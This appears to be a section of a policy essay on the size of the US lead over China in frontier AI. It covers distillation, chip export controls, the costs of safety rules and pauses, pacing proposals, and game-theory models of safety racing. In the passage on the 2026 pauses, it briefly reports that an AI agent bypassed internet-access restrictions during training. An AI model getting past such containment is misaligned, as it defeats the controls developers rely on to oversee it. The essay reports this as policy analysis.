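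Drafting is the term for every way a follower gains from the leader's work. IFP's calculation attributes the whole difference between 13 months and 6.5 to distillation, which also leaves little room for other kinds of drafting. ChinaTalk's analyst thinks these matter, because a company that waits a few months can buy the same training data and practice tasks for far less, and can use published ideas or steal unpublished ones. If they help much, either distillation contributes less than IFP thinks or the American lead without any drafting would exceed 13 months.

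Anson Ho of Epoch AI sees little reason to expect Chinese companies to make up for scarce chips with better algorithms, since companies with more compute can run more experiments. Even a company that immediately understood a rival's innovation would need a new training run of perhaps three months to copy it, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime.

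Talent contributes less than compute to the US lead because both countries have plenty of it. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research showing that, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions six years later. But Stanford found that the migration of AI talent to the United States had dropped by 89% since 2017.

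### How much does distillation explain?

American developers now spend more than half their computing resources on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems repeatedly and receives a reward when it succeeds. A developer that is behind can skip much of this trial and error by training its model on worked solutions from the finished one. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

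*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington national-security think tank CNAS, describes three other uses of a stronger model: inventing training tasks, cleaning data, and grading another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

Chinese companies appear to do this on a large scale. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) summarised Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions with Claude. CNAS cites an estimate that these interactions yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. By comparison, DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens in the stage of R1's training where the model imitates good answers. In September Anthropic reported that the activity had increased, and that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months.

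Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded. A memo from Fudan University in Shanghai describes distillation as a widely accepted technique in the industry. American companies use it too. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of training its own model, according to Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But Moonshot had published that model for others to use, whereas Anthropic's complaint is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service.

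Several critics accept that the copying happens but doubt that it matters so much. Beren (2026), drawing on experience at the AI developer Zyphra, argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning, which the copying company still has to carry out. He adds that Chinese companies could pay experts at home to write similar data, but choose distillation because it is much cheaper. If so, blocking distillation would raise their costs more than it would limit how capable their models can become. But American models can also do the grading in reinforcement learning, as CNAS points out, so distillation may help there too.

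Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examines what the three companies asked Claude to do and calls the impact "very mixed". Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before restricting access to models.

Nobody outside the companies can currently establish how much distillation helps Chinese models. CNAS, which favours strong action, explains that a proper experiment would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do better on coding and science than on abstract puzzles, which is consistent with heavy distillation but also with a decision to concentrate on commercially useful skills. IFP's estimate of 6.5 months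 is therefore an extrapolation from limited experiments. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation.

New defences will provide better evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and have improved their detection of suspicious requests. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are harvesting 90% to 99% less data. OpenAI says its own testers' attempts to extract hidden reasoning used to succeed 54% of the time and now succeed less than 1% of the time.

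These figures measure how much data escapes, and the effect on Chinese models may be much smaller. Resellers in China still offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Coding is especially hard to protect because customers have to see the code and the actions that produced it. Coding was also the main target of MiniMax, which accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million interactions.

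Even unrestricted distillation has a limit. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says he did so partly because he thought copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would hardly let the company surpass it.

### Export controls and overseas data centres

Export controls maintain the American advantage in compute. Since 2019 the US and Dutch governments have blocked sales to China of the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Since December 2024 American rules have also banned sales to China of the very fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei has gotten better at linking many chips together,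 but its network still has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

China therefore still relies on American chips. 80,000 Hours expects them to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. In 2026 Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the legal limits, and smugglers brought in more powerful chips. Renting was the largest channel, mostly through data centres in Malaysia and Singapore. American law restricted the sale of chips but not their remote use, so Alibaba and ByteDance could reportedly train their flagship models abroad on chips they weren't allowed to buy.

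The rule of 16 November 2026 was meant to close this channel. Tom's Hardware reports that it has already left data centres in the region with spare capacity and allegedly led Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, to postpone releases. If the rule works, most of its effect should appear in 2027, because Chinese companies had already trained many of their current models. Enforcement has worked before. After American pressure led Malaysia to require permits for exporting AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

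### Could tighter policy secure 12 to 24 months?

Anthropic claimed in *2028* that it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". The conditions are demanding: governments would have to suppress smuggling, end offshore access, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and disrupt distillation. The table below uses IFP's conversion rate to test the claim roughly in two cases, one where distillation continues to recover half the lead and one where it stops completely.

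| American compute advantage | Lead if distillation continues | Lead if distillation stops |
|---|---|---|
| 16-fold, as in 2026 | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| 48-fold, if China lost the two-thirds of its compute that comes from American chips | 9 months | 18 months |
| 170-fold | 12 months | 24 months |

A 12-month lead looks achievable on these figures, but only if defences against distillation are almost completely effective. An 18-month lead would also require China to lose every American chip, including those already in Chinese data centres, which no export rule can retrieve. A 24-month lead would require the advantage to reach about 170-fold, more than three times the 50-fold American advantage in chip production.

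The upper part of Anthropic's range therefore depends on the lead compounding, which the formula leaves out. Anthropic expects this because more compute allows more experiments and better models help to build their successors. That could happen, but the estimates for 2026 don't yet show it. The lead could also be shorter, since at the faster of MIRI's two rates even a 48-fold advantage would be worth only about 11 months.

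Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls because they would leave more chips for American buyers at a time when cloud companies can't get enough. But Anthropic says its own defences against distillation might cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue. IFP and Epoch support its central claim about compute, and it quotes Chinese executives who name the shortage of chips as a main constraint. The 24-month figure has no comparable support.

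### Where China is level or ahead

All these estimates concern the capability of the best models, and China does better on several other measures. It accounted for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. It also holds about 74% of AI patents, although American patents receive more than half of the citations from later patents.

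China has a large lead in open models. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026, according to figures that Sequoia cites. Most American AI start-ups seem to use Chinese open models somewhere in their products. But popularity with developers doesn't always bring in money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

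China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian argues that this matters little for frontier AI, because industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity and power can't replace missing chips. But cheap electricity makes less efficient chips more practical, which could help China run AI throughout its economy even if its best models stay months behind.

Qian thinks many Americans treat such strengths as signs that China is about to overtake the United States in frontier AI. She asked people in Washington how large the US lead would have to be before the country could risk slowing down, and none of them had a clear answer.

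## How much of the lead would safety measures cost?

Testing and disclosure rules would probably shorten the US lead by days or weeks. A complete halt would eliminate the lead, perhaps in six months or perhaps in a little over a year. Delayed releases and limits on compute fall in between, and their effect depends mostly on how much Chinese developers rely on American work.

### Testing and disclosure

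The measures that would reduce the US lead least require companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which target frontier developers, consist mostly of requirements like these.

The blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of safety testing in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He put the yearly spending of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run such tests, at about $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a large company doing the same work at higher salaries. He thought training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity,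 staffing and delay, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, the demands he expected next.

Alexander assumed that the United States could train a model ten times as big as China's best. If training cost 2% more, the model could be only about 9.8 times as big. That drop is about 3% of a doubling, or roughly three days at IFP's rate of about 3.25 months per doubling of compute. Training costs would have to rise by about 24% to take a whole month off the lead. Alexander also considers what would happen if he were wrong by a factor of ten and ten such rules accumulated. Training would then cost about twice as much, and the lead would shrink by 3.25 months.

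Rohit Krishnan replied in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* (Strange Loop Canon) that a safety team's budget is a poor guide to how much it slows everyone else. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, but he thinks the department slows the business by far more than that. When researchers have to coordinate with evaluators and lawyers, each round of experiments takes longer. He also expects rules to multiply once they exist, as financial regulation did after 2008.

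Krishnan doesn't measure the drag at Facebook, and Alexander's 1% already included a tenfold allowance for friction. But Krishnan's point changes the calculation, because a company that works more slowly falls further behind every month, whereas one that pays 2% more for every training run stays about the same distance behind where it would have been. If compliance made American developers 2.5% slower, they would lose about nine days of progress a year. At 10%, they would lose more than a month a year, and a lead of six and a half months would last a little over five years if Chinese developers kept their pace.

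Alexander's estimate doesn't cover rules on how people use AI. For example, Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required schools, hospitals and businesses to assess every year whether their AI systems discriminated. Alexander thinks such rules are more dangerous to the American position because they slow adoption, the area where China is strongest, and a compute advantage can't make up for that. Reliability standards for medical or industrial AI could also slow adoption, although they might make people more willing to use it.

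Some safety rules might lengthen the lead by making theft harder. SB 53, for example, requires companies to report how they protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Krishnan doubts this would help much, since companies already guard weights worth billions of dollars and he saw little sign that theft was driving Chinese progress.

Chip policy affects the US lead much more than testing rules do. Alexander cites an IFP projection that the United States would add about ten times as much new compute as China in 2026 if smuggling continued at its usual rate, but only about twice as much if Nvidia could sell its advanced chips to China. Had that lower ratio lasted, the lead would have shrunk by more than seven months at IFP's conversion rate, compared with three days for the testing rules.

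### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted some of their training for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in August in reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to deploy. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused further work on its most capable models after an agent bypassed restrictions on internet access during training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI set no date for resuming and said it first needed to be confident in additional safeguards.

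The August pauses therefore lasted weeks, which would be a noticeable but tolerable part of a six-month lead. They are weak evidence of how much regulation would shorten the lead, though. The companies stopped only part of their work. They were also repairing security failures, which may have taken more or less time than a regular testing programme would. Nobody outside the companies knows when their next models would otherwise have been ready. The American lead seemed to grow that autumn despite the pauses, but Chinese developers were also losing access to chips and distilled data.

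The pauses show that a company will accept some delay without a law requiring it. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until companies had shared safety standards. But a company that stops for longer loses ground to American rivals well before it loses ground to Chinese ones. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported a growing belief among AI leaders that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that no company could risk starting one alone. A national rule would remove that obstacle within the United States.

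### Delayed release

A government could let companies keep building models but make them wait longer before release, so that testers have more time to find dangers. According to ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis of what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down, the true lead would probably survive such a delay and perhaps grow.

Chinese developers save time by learning from new American models. This is called drafting, after the way a cyclist saves effort by riding close behind another. ChinaTalk's analyst supposes that drafting saves Chinese developers about six months and that American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months. Chinese developers would then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance between the two countries may hardly change.

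If only half of Chinese developers' progress depended on released American models, delaying releases by six months would set Chinese models back by three months and publicly available American models by six. The American lead on public rankings would shrink by three months, while the lead of American companies' internal models would grow by three. Politicians who watched only the rankings might conclude that the policy was failing.

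Followers also learn from news of what is possible. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several other companies built similar models soon after OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering. Delaying a release postpones this kind of imitation too, unless employees talk or change jobs.

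The nearest thing to a test came in November 2026, when Zhipu missed the planned release date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The new American rule on renting chips abroad could push the release into 2027. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explained why the safeguards would affect developers sooner than the chip rule. Developers use distilled data mainly in post-training, the later stage that refines how a model performs particular tasks. They need huge amounts of compute for pretraining, which builds a model's basic abilities, so the chip rule mainly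 affects the next generation of models.

Zhipu's delay fits the claim that followers slow down when they can draw less on the leaders' work. But the evidence covers one model and comes from an anonymous source, and the two restrictions overlapped. Zhipu still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models about three or four times its size. Moonshot has denied that its recent gains came from distillation, and instead credits changes to its model's architecture.

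Delayed release gives defenders time to prepare for misuse of a new model, but it doesn't slow the growth of capability, as ChinaTalk's analyst acknowledges. Companies would use more powerful models internally for longer before the public saw them. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test, so delaying the models' release would not have prevented it.

### Proposals for pacing the frontier

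Limits on compute or automated research slow capability growth. ChinaTalk expects them to shrink the lead substantially but probably not eliminate it. Each step up in capability requires a multiple of the previous compute, so a company that gives up half its chips loses only one doubling of compute. Chinese developers would also have weaker American models to learn from.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four ways to do this. It recommends starting with the simplest and then choosing either the second or the third.

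| Option | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Temporary halt | Companies stop improving frontier models, for example by using all their compute to serve customers. | Companies could stockpile training data and jump ahead afterwards. |
| 2. Compute floors | Companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, whose code and results they publish. | Most of the extra time comes early, when the models are less dangerous. |
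| 3. Older models only | Companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research. |
| 4. Risk cap | Independent assessors estimate the risk each company creates, and the company must stay below a limit. | Estimates are subjective, and companies will press for low ones. |

Under the publication rule in the second option, auditors would not have to separate safety research from work that makes models more capable. A company could still use that compute to advance its models, but it would pay the full cost and share the results with its competitors.

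The project considers the fourth option the best if a government could run it well, because companies would be free to advance whenever they could show that doing so was safe. Its example of a limit is a 1% chance per month of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It acknowledges that this is enormously high compared with the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures. Measured per hour, it is about 14,000 times as high, and the outcome would be far worse. Even an ambitious pacing policy would therefore fall far short of high assurance of safety.

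Anton Leicht is less certain that anyone has a workable design. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he objects to a pause because the country might resume from a worse position. He prefers pacing, which means choosing a speed and going faster when security and public institutions can cope. But he complains that nobody has settled what pacing would mean in practice, so opponents attack proposals its advocates never made, and advocates promise benefits that might not appear. He expects the government to attempt some form of pacing before long, and to pick a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one. The AI Futures Project's options partly answer his complaint, though the project calls them tentative.

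The strongest claim that pacing would sacrifice little comes from Avi Parrack of Forethought, a research organisation. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that pacing may slow the United States little or not at all overall, because its real advantage is having about nine times China's compute. As AI improves, a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and experiments, and can put more AI workers into the economy and, if necessary, the armed forces. On this view, the chips matter more than the months of lead that the AI Futures Project is willing to give up.

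If Parrack is right, the design of a limit matters a great deal. A rule that stopped companies from building data centres would give up the advantage his argument depends on. The AI Futures Project's compute floors would preserve it, because the chips would stay in use and companies could move them back to training if China came too close to catching up.

### What a cut in compute would cost

The following arithmetic is only an illustration, starting from IFP's 16-fold compute advantage, which converts to a 13-month lead without drafting. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, and the conversion assumes that better methods and more chips together normally advance the frontier by the equivalent of one doubling of compute every 3.25 months.

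Suppose a law halves the compute American companies use to develop frontier models, and this compute then grows as fast as before. The American compute advantage would fall from 16-fold to eightfold, and the lead without drafting would fall by 3.25 months, to 9.75 months. The lead that remains after drafting depends on how drafting works. It might always close half of the gap, so Chinese developers would gain less from it as they get closer. Or it might close a fixed 6.5 months of the gap, which would be worse for the United States.

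| Compute left for frontier development | American advantage | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting recovers half | Lead if drafting is worth 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 16-fold | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8-fold | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| A quarter | 4-fold | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |
| A tenth | 1.6-fold | 2.2 months | 1.1 months | None |

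After a halving, the lead disappears only if drafting is worth at least 9.75 months, 50% more than IFP estimates for distillation. After a cut to a quarter, IFP's estimate is enough to eliminate the lead. Treating the value of drafting as fixed probably exaggerates the danger when the lead is nearly gone, because a follower has little left to learn from a leader it has almost caught.

The AI Futures Project's compute floors would leave 5% of a company's compute for making models more capable, and the project assumes that the published safety research would help as much as another 5%. The combined 10% resembles the bottom row of the table. The actual cut in compute for improving capabilities would be less than tenfold, because companies already use much of their compute to serve customers. But if the floors stayed in place for long, the lead could become very small.

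A lasting cut in the growth rate of compute, by contrast, causes a delay that keeps growing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the effect of such a cut on an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the system completes about half the time. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The paper supports one premise of this model with data from two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, in which the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. However, nobody has yet observed an actual slowdown.

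Suppose that American progress falls to half its old pace and stays there. If China kept up its own pace, it would gain half a month every month, and a lead of 6.5 months would be gone after 13. But China would slow down as well if it depends on American work. Let s be the fraction by which American progress slows, and d the share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress. China then slows by d × s, and the lead lasts for

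6.5 ÷ [s × (1 − d)] months.

| American slowdown | d = 0 | d = 25% | d = 50% | d = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows by a quarter | 26 months | 35 months | 52 months | 104 months |
| Progress slows by half | 13 months | 17 months | 26 months | 52 months |
| Progress stops | 6.5 months | 9 months | 13 months | 26 months |

A natural guess for d is 50%, because IFP found that distillation recovers about half of the lead. But d is a share of progress, not a share of the lead, so its true value could be much higher or lower.

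Drafting shortens the American lead, but it also makes the lead shrink more slowly when the United States slows down. Better defences against distillation would reduce both effects. If they worked perfectly and there were no other drafting, the lead would eventually grow to 13 months and d would fall to zero. A halt would then use up the lead in 13 months, the same time as with a 6.5-month lead and d at 50%. The defences would still help, because the United States would be further ahead for most of those 13 months.

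### A full halt

The AI Futures Project puts the current US lead at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. The one-year estimate is close to the 13 months in the table but doesn't independently confirm it, because both figures rest on a judgement about how much China depends on American work.

The United States could not safely use the whole year. A new training run takes perhaps three months, so American companies would have to restart well before China caught up. The US government would also need to know how far China had got, which is becoming harder as Chinese companies start to keep their best models to themselves. A halt of six to nine months looks more realistic on these assumptions. The project thinks that a halt like this, used wisely, would reduce the risk substantially, but it is far shorter than the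 many years Lifland thinks necessary.

A halt also would not stop all progress. Researchers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, and stockpiled data would let companies advance quickly once the halt ended. Part of the time gained could then be lost within a few months.

### Chinese progress without American help

All these estimates assume that China can't quickly replace what it gets from the United States. According to The Business Times' source, Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, and Chinese data centres couldn't make up the shortfall. If that is typical, China would progress slowly on its own, but developers differ. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while Zhipu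 and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

American restrictions may speed up China's shift to domestic chips. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba have told investors that they expect Chinese developers to rely increasingly on these chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. A slowdown that lasted into the 2030s would be much riskier than one in 2027, because China might no longer be short of compute by then.

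China could also pool its chips, the first objection Parrack considers. An older forecast by the AI Futures Project supposed that China might gather 10% of the world's advanced compute in a single national project, while the leading American company had 15% to 20%. The American advantage would then be at most twofold, worth about two to three months at IFP's rate even without drafting. Halving American compute would eliminate that advantage. The forecast is close to a worst case, because it used figures from 2024 and assumed that China would pool nearly everything while American companies stayed separate. But it shows that the 16-fold advantage depends partly on how Chinese companies are organised, which Beijing can change faster than it can build chip factories.

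### Talent and customers

Krishnan suspects that the most sought-after young researchers would avoid companies with a lot of compliance work. A reader who knows many AI researchers replied under his essay that most of them want the technology developed with some care, and that many had moved to Anthropic. Axios reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in the summer of 2026 asking Washington to support international ways to pace AI. People who ask for limits are unlikely to emigrate because of moderate ones, but researchers might not stay in their jobs if a long halt kept them from training any models.

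The AI Futures Project also thinks extra talent would help China less than people expect, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model, a thousand times as many researchers, all as good as the best in the field today, would make progress only 25 times as fast. An advantage of two to four times in talent would barely matter by comparison.

Customers move more easily than researchers. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Among users of Cursor, a programming tool, the most popular model changed almost every month in 2025. OpenRouter's users care more about price than most large firms do, so its usage figures probably overstate how many customers would leave. Losing customers would matter for the lead because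 revenue pays for American compute. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some income under either of its scenarios but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese rivals. The compute floors would reduce the loss, because companies could keep selling access to their existing models.

### When AI speeds up its own development

The arithmetic above treats every month of lead as equally valuable. That could become badly wrong if AI systems take over most AI research. At 25 times today's rate of progress, the figure in the AI Futures Project's model, one month would bring about as much progress as two years do now. A country that reached this stage two months before its rival could be four years ahead by today's standards, and a delay that now looks minor might decide who got there first. Krishnan's strongest objection concerns this case, although he doesn't think it very likely. He writes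 that if self-improvement happens and the race is close, every month matters and a rule that slows American developers could be disastrous.

It is very uncertain how fast progress would become. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues see evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but think it is less clear how this would affect the growth of capability. Compute would also remain a bottleneck, which favours the country with more of it. The reader who replied to Krishnan on talent doubted that being first would be decisive, because a rival could start a few months later and then improve faster. But he conceded that the leader might prevent this by using its new wealth to buy up the world's chips.

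Self-improvement also affects when a slowdown is worthwhile. The AI Futures Project would slow down sharply once AI can do all of a company's software engineering, because the danger is greatest after that and capable models can help with safety research. Its members' median forecasts for reaching that point range from 2027 to 2030, and the members disagree about whether to slow down sharply before then. Slowing early could use up months of lead that would be worth far more later. But American companies can't yet protect their models against a determined government, so if they race to that point, China could steal the resulting model soon afterwards. The project thinks that slowing capability while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

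## Does a race make it rational to cut safety?

A country that can spare a few weeks of its lead may still cut safety if it expects its rival to do the same. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when this would be rational. Researchers who have applied it to AI reach different answers, mainly because they assume different things about how the danger compares with the benefit of winning.

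### Trading safety for speed

Much of the later work builds on a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each of the n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
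4. The AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the notation of the China objection, e is C/H, the harm from losing divided by the harm from a catastrophe. µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. At µ = 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible skill to the highest.

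Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In their simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival that is equally safe. The cost is that its AI is less safe by ε whenever it wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the cost balance at

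s = µ / (e × n),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

If two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both start with full precautions and one relaxes by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. That raises its expected payoff by about 0.01, while the added danger lowers it by only 0.005, because the team wins only half the time. So it relaxes, its rival does the same, and they continue until s = 0.5, where the gain from relaxing by another point would equal the loss. The risk of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be if both were fully safe. But a team that went back to full safety alone would win only one time in eight, and its expected payoff would fall to 0.125.

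### Hostility, numbers and knowledge

In one of the model's two other cases, each team knows only its own capability x. It then chooses s = x/k, up to a maximum of 1, where k = e(n − 1) + 1. Strong teams therefore take more care than weak ones.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level s depends on its lead Δ over the second team. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level, again capped at 1, that the leader can choose without making it worthwhile for the second team to overtake.

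| What teams know | Risk of disaster when µ is small | Risk when µ is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en | 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)k], if µ < k | kⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)], if µ < e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

At µ = 1, the formulas give these risks:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
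|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Less hostility lowers the risk in every row. Adding teams raises the risk in these rows, but it can lower the risk when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

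The race also becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. This knowledge gives a weak team a reason to take risks and a leader with a close rival a reason to hurry. The United States and China probably fall between the last two rows, because published test scores show roughly where each side stands but companies keep some models private.

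The formula s = Δ/e supports part of Amodei's argument for chip controls, because a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched rivals are also especially dangerous. But treating China's success as a catastrophe raises e, and doubling e halves the amount of safety a given lead allows.

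Nobody has measured µ or e for real developers, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down and that every team keeps building. In Stafford's model, according to Hatz, investing in safety can increase the risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

### Two games with different advice

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, describes a simpler choice. Two countries can develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each can proceed carefully or accelerate by paying less attention to risk. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of getting there first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. The first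 country to develop AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

When the rival is careful, accelerating pays if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

This is the China objection's inequality in different notation, where 0.5 − x is Δq (the added risk of losing the lead), A − B is C, and c is Δp × H.

Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%, so the left side equals 2. In the tables below, the American payoff comes first in each pair. With a small shared danger, c = 1, the payoffs are:

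| | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **US accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

These payoffs make the race a prisoner's dilemma. The United States gets a payoff of 7 instead of 6 by accelerating if China is careful, and 5 instead of 3 if China also accelerates. China faces the same choice, so both accelerate and get 5, although both would have got 6 if both had been careful.

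With a larger danger, c = 4, the advice changes:

| | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **US accelerates** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The United States now does better by being careful if China is careful, but it should still accelerate if China does. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, a coordination game or a stag hunt. It has two equilibria, and which one the countries reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

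The same payoffs show how much trust is enough. Let t be the probability that China will be careful. The United States should be careful if

t > (Δq × C) / (Δp × H).

With c = 4, it needs to be more than 50% confident. If c were 10, it would need to be more than 20% confident. If c were 1, t would have to exceed 200%, which is impossible.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely a catastrophe must be to turn the race from a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. The threshold is W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from a catastrophe, both measured relative to a world in which nobody builds the AI. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more.

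The harm from losing to China doesn't affect that threshold, because a country can't lose to a rival that has paused, but it does affect how sure the country must be that its rival will pause. Suppose that winning is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −9, and the risk of catastrophe is 20%. If a rival's victory is worth −1, a country should pause when it is more than 44% sure that the rival will pause too. If a rival's victory is worth −5, it needs to be more than 71% sure. Fear of Chinese dominance therefore raises the confidence a country needs before it agrees to pause, but doesn't make agreeing irrational.

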